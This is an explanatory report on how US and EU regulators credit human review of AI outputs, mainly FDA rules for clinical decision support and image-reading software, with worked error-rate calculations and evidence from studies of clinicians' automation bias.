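# How much risk reduction regulators credit to human review of AI decisions

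## What it means to credit human review, and how to calculate it

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines an AI system's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. For example, a hospital program uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend one antibiotic. A doctor reads the recommendation and either prescribes that drug or chooses another. This example comes from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which medical software it regulates as a device. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against this program if, among other things, the doctor can independently check the basis for the recommendation. If the maker offered the same program directly to patients, it would count as a device.

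Credit is the reduction in assessed risk or legal duties that a rule grants because a person reviews an AI system's output. For example, a doctor's part in a decision has changed the legal duties of the AI system's maker. Whether a reviewer deserves credit depends on how often they notice bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones.

Three bodies of rules treat the human reviewer differently. Under US medical device law, the FDA oversees software that interprets scans or guides treatment, unless an exemption applies. The EU AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), those duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. US bank regulators expect banks to manage the risks of relying on models. They restated how banks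 should do this in April 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three oversight roles: approving each decision, monitoring the system and stepping in on exceptions, and setting objectives and looking at overall performance. Only the first is human review. The other two may be useful, but most outputs take effect before the people in those roles have looked at them.

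### Five forms of credit

The largest credit for human review is exempting the product from regulation. The US Congress excluded some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device, on four conditions. One is that the software lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. This condition concerns what clinicians are able to do, so a maker can meet it without knowing how many wrong recommendations they actually catch.

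The EU's AI Act lists four grounds on which a system can drop out of the high-risk class, and one of them involves human review. That ground covers software that compares finished human decisions with earlier ones, such as a program that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies, as long as nobody replaces the original assessment "without proper human review". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive, which again describes the review and not its results.

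Outside such exceptions, the AI Act requires human review of high-risk systems but does not credit it with reducing risk. The European Commission reasons that a system's purpose determines its risk class, and a human reviewer cannot change that purpose. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring someone to look at the output.

Regulators can also ask for a test of the person and the system together, and credit their combined performance. The usual method is a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the device. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. With the AI's help, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a large net gain over working alone.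 The study is much weaker evidence that clinicians catch the AI's errors. In the 104 cases where they rejected a recommendation that differed from their first diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time.

Finally, an analyst can express the credit for human review as a number, as engineers who study hazards in chemical plants do when they assign a risk reduction factor to an operator's response to an alarm. The factor is the expected harm without the safeguard divided by the expected harm with it, so a factor of 10 means that a tenth of the harm remains. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the analyst has counted every safeguard. A number makes the credit easy to inspect, but the analyst may have assigned it without measuring how the people concerned perform.

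### The error formula

A reviewer overrides an AI output by replacing or rejecting it. Overrides can correct errors or introduce them, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well review works. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

The split between *c* and *f* has a long history in psychology. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. To raise *c* without raising *f*, the reviewer has to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

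Let *p* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them. Reviewers leave a share 1 − *c* of those errors in place. Among the correct outputs, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, they spoil a share *f*. The final error rate is therefore

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and *p* is 5%, so the AI makes 500 errors. If reviewers catch 40% of them, 300 remain, and counting only these catches gives a risk reduction factor of 500 ÷ 300, or 1.67. But the reviewers also see 9,500 correct outputs. If they wrongly change 2% of these, they add 190 errors, which brings the total to 490, only 10 fewer than without review. The actual factor is 500 ÷ 490, or 1.02.

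Review stops helping when the errors that reviewers add equal the errors they catch, that is, when *f* = *pc* ÷ (1 − *p*). In the example this happens at 200 ÷ 9,500, or about 2.1%. The threshold moves with the quality of the AI system:

| AI error rate | AI errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors caught at *c* = 40% | False override rate at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.4% |
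| 5% | 500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 10% |

The more accurate the AI, the fewer false overrides a reviewer can make before adding more errors than they correct. A reviewer who clearly reduced errors when the system was wrong in a fifth of cases can increase them after an upgrade, even if the reviewer's habits stay the same.

High credit is also hard to earn just by catching the AI's errors. If *f* is 2%, reviewers who caught all 500 errors would still introduce 190 of their own, so errors would fall only by a factor of 2.6. For errors to fall by a factor of 10, no more than 50 can remain in total. Reviewers who caught 95% of the AI's errors would miss 25, so they could spoil at most 25 of the 9,500 correct outputs, or about 0.26%.

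### Are these rates realistic?

Experiments suggest that a catch rate of 40% is not unduly pessimistic. The 2% false override rate may even be kind to the reviewers.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured how often clinicians rejected wrong and correct AI recommendations. The 68 participants, most of them nurses, each judged 21 short fictional cases, 10 with correct recommendations and 11 with deliberately wrong ones. They rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the correct ones. They did not have to supply the right answer, so their catch rate was at most 50%. The researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections, which may have raised both rates.

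If every rejection counts as a correction, review in that experiment cut the error rate from 52% to 34%, because so many of the recommendations were wrong to begin with. With the same catch rate and false override rate, review of the system that errs 5% of the time would raise the number of errors from 500 to more than 1,800, because reviewers would miss 250 errors and add about 1,565. Real reviewers would probably behave differently with such a system. The experiment's participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so they had good reason to distrust it. A catch rate or false override rate means little unless one also knows how often the AI was wrong when the rate was measured.

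*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a person's own correct answer, the person kept that answer in 80% of cases. That figure leaves out the cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. By a rough calculation from the averages across datasets, people and AI began with the same wrong answer in about 10% of all cases, and the AI alone was wrong in 13%. Including the shared mistakes lowers the catch rate from 80% to about 45%.

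People in these datasets also resisted good advice, adopting a correct AI answer that contradicted their own only 34% of the time. This implies a false override rate of roughly 18%. Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on the advice too little overall and could not distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar pattern for Barrett's esophagus, a disorder of the lining of the gullet. In 16% of all cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis.

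### Two reasons why errors get through

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' confidence. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

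Omission can lower the catch rate even if reviewers carefully check every case they see. Suppose 250 of the 500 errors in the worked example are cases the system should have flagged but did not, and reviewers look only at flagged cases. If they catch 40% of the errors they see, they correct 100 of the 500, so the true catch rate is 20%.

The other reason is dependent errors, which two checkers tend to make on the same cases even when neither defers to the other. The second check then adds less than it seems to. For example, a radiologist may well misread the same scans as the software. So a regulator who knows that doctors diagnose correctly 90% of the time cannot set the catch rate at 90%, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average.

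*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* helps to separate automation bias, where physicians defer to the AI, from errors they would have made without it. Physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion made a first diagnosis that matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The researchers also ran the AI in the background for physicians who never saw its suggestions, and those physicians made the same error as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A good part of the apparent deference may therefore be shared error, and telling physicians to be more sceptical of the software would do little for cases they would have got wrong on their own.

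Data from Berger and colleagues support the same conclusion. They simulated a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled disagreements between the AI and a first person. The second person chose the right answer in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The same caution applies to rules that call for two reviewers in sequence, since both may get the same cases wrong.

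### Weighting errors by harm

The calculation so far counts every error the same, but errors are rarely equally serious in the decisions that regulators care about. Prescribing a broader antibiotic than the patient needs is a mistake, but prescribing penicillin to a patient with a severe penicillin allergy can kill them.

The formula can also account for how much harm each type of error does. The harm with review is the number of AI errors that slip through times their average harm, plus the number of errors reviewers add times theirs. The risk reduction factor is the harm from the AI's errors without review divided by that sum. In the worked example, if an AI error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the harm is 5,000 units without review. With review it is 3,190, of which 3,000 comes from the AI's remaining errors and 190 from the reviewers', so the factor rises from 1.02 to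 1.57. If a false override instead does ten times as much harm as an AI error, the factor is 0.23, so review greatly increases the total harm.

It matters just as much which of the AI's errors reviewers catch. Say that 50 of the 500 errors are severe, at 100 units of harm each, and the other 450 are mild, at one unit each. Reviewers catch 200 errors in every row below, and the table leaves out false overrides to isolate the effect:

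| What reviewers catch | Harm before review | Harm after review | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mild errors | 5,450 | 5,250 | 1.04 |
| 20 severe and 180 mild errors | 5,450 | 3,270 | 1.67 |
| 50 severe and 150 mild errors | 5,450 | 300 | 18 |

A reviewer who catches 40% of errors may therefore reduce harm very little or a great deal, depending on how severe those errors are. If severe errors are easier to spot, an unweighted catch rate understates the reviewer's effect, but severe errors can also look ordinary on the screen. Only results broken down by severity can show which is the case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports such results for a tool that helps people check requests for court judgments against defendants who have not responded. Reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate than reviewers without it, on both major and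 minor errors. On one class of major errors, the improvement came from correct rejections, which rose by 33 percentage points, while on a class of minor errors it came from correct acceptances, which rose by 13 points.

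## US clinical software exempt from device rules because a clinician can review it

In the United States, clinical software is not legally a medical device if clinicians can check the basis for its advice and it meets three other conditions. Its maker can then sell it without FDA clearance or approval. The agency's rules for devices already on the market do not apply either, according to the law firm Haynes Boone in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

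Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In its guidance on that section, the FDA sets out four criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
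3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Regulators give credit for human review under the last criterion, the review condition. The other three limit which software can qualify for the exemption. Software that analyzes X-rays is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its output. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is also a device.

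The reviewer can be almost anyone with a license to provide care. The FDA counts physicians, nurses, pharmacists, dentists, clinical social workers and technologists as health care professionals. A maker has to state which of them the product is for, but the FDA gives their review the same credit whether the user is a specialist or a newly qualified nurse.

### What makers have to disclose

The FDA last reissued its guidance on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy the review condition in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give clinicians:

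- the product's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, and any gaps, such as missing or corrupted data.

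The agency also warns against information overload, and suggests putting the most relevant information first.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much the exemption depends on what a program discloses. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer, using a database of clinical studies. Another ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way. The chemotherapy program is exempt because it identifies the full study reports, points out the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device. The FDA reaches both conclusions without considering how often either ranking is right or how often a clinician would notice a bad one.

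A maker also cannot substitute test results for disclosure. In another example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reported its overall performance. The program is still a device, partly because clinicians cannot see how the cases were divided by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The review condition does not rule out a program with mediocre accuracy, as long as the maker honestly reports that accuracy in the documentation.

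Some of these disclosures could well help a reviewer. For example, a doctor who can see that the program had no allergy record for the patient knows to check for allergies. But most of the required information describes the program in general, while the reviewer has to judge whether its recommendation for a particular patient is wrong.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. In a series of paired examples, the FDA shows how a modest change in a program's task or data can bring it under device regulation:

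| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| The same cardiovascular program | Also uses genetic data with no established relevance | Input data |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
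| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Urgency and input data |
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyzes the image itself to produce the findings | Images |

The programs in the left column each give a single answer, which complicates their legal status. The FDA normally reads "recommendations" in the statute to mean a set of options, so a program that issues one specific output does not qualify for the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the agency intends not to enforce the device rules. Such a program is still outside the exemption Congress wrote, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy without new legislation.

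That policy works best when the software is right. If the software errs, clinicians see only an inappropriate option, when a longer list might have included the correct one. But a list may offer only limited protection. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the assistant displayed several possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and physicians still often ended up with the same wrong diagnosis as the software, although many would have made that mistake without it.

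### How the 2026 guidance differs from the 2022 version

The FDA's previous guidance, dated 28 September 2022 (Katten, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*), was stricter. Under it, a program that gave a single recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, was a device. The industry disliked the guidance, and McCarty (2026) writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that it "set a dismal record for pushback". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and was holding back innovation.

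The FDA published the replacement guidance on 6 January 2026. *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that the agency presented it as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026) calls the updates incremental, and the four criteria are unchanged. But if a program gives only one answer, the new enforcement policy can determine whether it has to go through device review.

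In 2022 the FDA considered urgency when deciding whether a software output counted as a recommendation. Under the 2026 guidance, it considers urgency when deciding whether a clinician can review the output, and the 29 January reissue removed references to time-critical decisions left over from the older approach. Urgency now matters mainly because it prevents review, so the exemption relies more on the assumption that clinicians with enough time will review the advice properly.

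On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin reports in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Three weeks later, the reissued guidance on decision support still listed a document with the same title among the agency's existing policies.

### The evidence the FDA asks for

The legal test is what the maker intends the software to enable, and the FDA judges that mostly from the software's design and labeling. The FDA says that in some cases developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their product meets the review condition. Such a test could show that clinicians find and understand the supporting information without including any wrong recommendations for them to catch.

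The FDA recognizes automation bias and says it grows in urgent situations, when users lack the time to consider other information. Its only source for this passage is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, published long before doctors could consult a language model. The paper is a reasonable basis for excluding urgent decisions, but the exemption is meant for clinicians who have time to think, and the paper is a poor guide to how they behave.

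### Wrong advice without an emergency

Later experiments have tested clinicians under much less time pressure. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional diagnostic resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

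Physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given suggestions with planted errors. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The error-free group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the second group received good advice in half of its cases. If both groups did equally well with good advice, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That would be a fairly high catch rate, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never looked at the wrong advice.

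Physicians caught fewer errors in a more routine task. Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the participants called the drafts trustworthy. Answering messages differs from choosing a treatment, but many clinicians will see AI output in this form, as finished text that needs only their approval.

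### When clinicians do check the basis

These experiments leave open whether the physicians looked at the reasons behind the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, required physicians to check those reasons, which the exemption assumes clinicians can do. The researchers built CORA, a system in which a language model answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer.

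Overall, the physicians did much better with CORA. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician correct before seeing it | Physician correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The catch rate was 34%. When CORA was wrong, physicians did worse after reviewing its sources than they had alone. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, a false override rate of about 10%.

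Physicians were more likely to change their answers when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. When CORA was right and the physician started with a wrong answer, physicians switched to the right one in 93 of 121 decisions where they saw support, compared with 17 of 50 where they saw none.

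So checking the basis for a recommendation protected physicians when the sources looked weak but misled them when the sources looked strong. Chanda and colleagues suggest this is because a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The evidence is limited because it covers only 48 decisions and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. A difficult question could also have made both the physician less certain and the citation more convincing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that being able to check the basis for a recommendation is itself a safeguard.

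An earlier study gave reason to doubt regulators' hope that explanations would protect clinicians from a flawed model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it also showed image-based explanations. The 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a benefit of up to about 7 points. The model could not have been exempt because it read images, but the experiment tested the same hope, that clinicians will reject a wrong output if they can see the grounds for it.

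### Who catches errors, and who benefits

Clinicians use some judgment in deciding whether to follow software's advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect advice. Wrong advice often reduced diagnostic performance, but where researchers measured agreement, participants followed wrong recommendations less often than correct ones. Experts and more self-confident participants were less likely to follow wrong advice.

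However, clinicians do not always reject recommendations they are suspicious of. Those studied by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

The clinicians who benefit most from AI advice may also be the least able to spot its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians perform better but did not help specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit. The US exemption gives the same credit to review by any licensed professional, so a maker can offer its software to the clinicians who need it most without showing that they can catch its mistakes.

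Clinicians may struggle to learn from experience that a program is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians used an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The physicians treated a series of patients and saw results that contained enough information to reveal the error, but they struggled to learn from them. Feedback in ordinary practice is usually slower and less clear, so such errors may be even harder to notice there.

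### The case for the exemption

The best defence of the exemption is that doctors already consult textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator has cleared, and remain responsible for their decisions. A program that finds the relevant guideline and applies it to the patient's record does similar work faster. Device review takes makers time and money, and if it keeps a useful program off the market, patients are left with the mistakes that unaided doctors make.

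The experiments support this argument. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, wrong answers fell from 215 to 128 after physicians saw CORA's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. At least one was correct in 62.3% of consultations without the AI assistant and 74.6% with it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

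*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also describes a randomized trial with a more favourable result for human review. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented facts, in 6.5% of a language model's responses. The researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, many of which they considered mild, and that combining the model with a cardiologist led to fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it would exclude any hallucinations they did not notice.

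Human review reduced errors compared with unaided physicians but added errors compared with CORA alone. CORA alone was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians who reviewed its answers were wrong in 128. The risk reduction factor is therefore 215 ÷ 128, or 1.7, relative to unaided physicians, and 92 ÷ 128, or 0.7, relative to CORA alone. A stronger model would not necessarily close the gap. With GPT-5 as its language model, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of these questions correctly. If physicians reacted to its advice as they did in the experiment, they would answer about 14% incorrectly, twice as many as CORA alone.

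Exam questions exaggerate this problem, because everything needed for the answer is on the page. With a real patient, a clinician can ask another question, repeat the examination or notice something missing from the record. Clinicians could therefore catch more errors in practice, or they could catch fewer because of interruptions and workload.

For an exempt program, the fairer comparison is with a doctor working without it, since Congress did not exempt software that treats patients by itself. The access argument holds up well on that comparison, but it is an argument that the software is useful, so its strength depends on how often the software is right. In the CORA experiment, good advice raised physicians' accuracy by 16 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by 18. If physicians reacted the same way to an exempt program and all errors were equally harmful, its advice would help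 on average as long as it was right more than about 53% of the time. Many programs would easily exceed that rate, but the exemption does not require makers to show the FDA that theirs do.

The comparison with textbooks is weaker because a doctor using a textbook must work out what applies to the patient, while a program can deliver a finished conclusion with references. In the Pakistani trial, wrong AI advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had conventional resources available.

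Whether such programs are better than books is also less clear than whether they are better than no aid. Chanda and colleagues had no group that used guidelines or search tools without CORA, and the simulated consultations barred all outside aids. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient care tasks.

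Congress allowed the health secretary to bring an exempt software function back under device regulation by finding, after public comment, that it "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Such a finding requires evidence of harm, but the device rules requiring makers to report deaths and serious injuries do not apply to exempt software.

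## Clearance of image-reading software on the evidence of reader studies

The exemption for decision support does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so its maker must take it through FDA review before selling it. The agency credits the clinician's review here too, but it asks for evidence that clinicians read images better with the software than without it. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the FDA has cleared over 1,000 AI algorithms, more than 75% of them for radiology. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

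### The 510(k) and De Novo routes

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, which the FDA (2025) describes in a notice on radiology software. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the agency. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding form of review. A type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically.

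Most makers of image-reading software use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies the FDA before marketing the device and must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.

The De Novo route is for a new type of device with no suitable predicate. The maker asks the FDA to place the device in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it sets the controls for that type, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate.

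Two sets of special controls cover software that marks or classifies findings on images. The FDA wrote the first in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), when it moved software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules and tooth decay from class III to class II. The second began with a De Novo decision in May 2018, and the FDA added it to the federal code in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025). Both were still in the code on 9 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 21*.

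| | Medical image analyzers (21 CFR 892.2070) | Detection and diagnosis software (21 CFR 892.2090) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draws attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal | Locates findings and also characterizes them |
| Required result with readers | The device improves reader performance in the intended use population | The device improves detection or diagnosis by the intended users, in a test with readers of matching training, certification and experience |
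| Testing of the software alone | The test plan must cover it | The maker must report separate results |
| Clinician's role | The device does not replace review by a qualified radiologist | The device does not replace a complete review by a clinician |

Both rules require a maker to show that readers perform better with the software. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for the software or requires the maker to report how often readers reject its wrong outputs.

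A device's legal definition can include the clinician who uses it. In April 2026 an order from the FDA (2026) moved two types of diagnostic device for skin lesions from class III to class II. The new category's official name limits use to "physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer".

### The reader study for a wrist fracture detector

The De Novo decision of 2018 concerned OsteoDetect, a program from Imagen Technologies that looks for fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone. It draws a box around any fracture it finds and otherwise labels the image "not detected". Its intended users range from family doctors to radiologists. They see the labelled X-ray next to the original and must not treat the program's output as the primary interpretation.

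Imagen first tested the program alone on 1,000 X-ray images, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. Three hand surgeons examined each image, and their majority opinion served as the correct answer. The program found 92.1% of the fractures (its sensitivity) and correctly reported no fracture in 90.2% of the images without one (its specificity).

The reader study then went as follows:

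1. Imagen drew 200 patient cases at random from the same database, with a design that guaranteed at least 25% fractures. In the end 89 cases (44.5%) had one. Each case contained two or three views of the wrist.
2. It recruited 24 readers, four from each of six groups: radiologists, orthopedic surgeons, emergency physicians, emergency physician assistants, internists and family doctors. They had 15 years of experience on average.
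3. Every reader judged all 200 cases twice, once with the program and once without. At least a month passed between sessions, to make it harder to remember the cases.
4. For each case, the reader said whether there was a fracture and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100%.

Statisticians call this a fully crossed, multi-reader, multi-case study. Health authorities often expect this design because readers vary so much, according to *From X-Rays to AI*. Because every reader judges every case both ways, a difference between the sessions cannot come from one group having better readers or easier cases.

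The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with a fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without a fracture. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Without OsteoDetect | With OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.840 | 0.889 |
| Fractures found (of 2,136 readings) | 1,596 (74.7%) | 1,715 (80.3%) |
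| Fracture-free cases cleared (of 2,664 readings) | 2,368 (88.9%) | 2,436 (91.4%) |
| Wrong answers (of 4,800 readings) | 836 (17.4%) | 649 (13.5%) |

The AUC rose by 0.049, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.080, and all six groups of readers improved. The summary's intervals for sensitivity and specificity are too narrow because they were calculated as if 24 readings of one X-ray came from 24 separate patients. But the main result is sound evidence that these readers did better with the program. The risk reduction factor relative to unaided readers is 836 ÷ 649, or about 1.3.

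The 1,000-image study tested the program without readers, so only the other study could have shown an improvement in readers' performance. However, the FDA wrote in its announcement of the decision that both studies had shown one.

In its summary, the FDA warns that users may rely too heavily on the absence of a finding by the program and miss fractures they would otherwise have seen. It treats this risk as mitigated because OsteoDetect only aids the clinician's own review, and because of the general and special controls. The FDA is therefore crediting human review with reducing the risk, which the reader study supports only indirectly.

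### Catch rates that fit the results

The OsteoDetect decision summary does not report readers' answers separately for the cases the software got wrong. Its totals put only loose limits on how often readers corrected those errors.

Suppose that the program's error rates on single images also hold for whole cases. It would then miss 7.9% of fractures and raise a false alarm in 9.8% of cases without one. Over 4,800 readings, readers would face about 430 wrong outputs and 4,370 correct ones. They made 649 errors. Some of these may be program errors that they let through, and the rest correct outputs that they overrode. Very different mixtures give the same total:

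| Catch rate | False override rate | Readers' error rate in the study | Readers' error rate if the program's errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.8% | 13.5% | 21% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 17% |
| 100% | 14.9% | 13.5% | 12% |

So the published results are consistent with readers who catch almost none of the program's errors and with readers who catch all of them. The difference would matter if the program became less accurate, for example at a hospital with unusual patients or an incompatible X-ray machine. If the program's errors doubled and the readers behaved as before, those who caught 8% of the errors would do worse than unaided readers, whose error rate was 17.4%, while those who caught all of them would still do much better.

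OsteoDetect's specificity was 75% to 78% on images taken after surgery, compared with 93% to 95% on other images. Its overall accuracy can therefore change considerably with the mix of patients.

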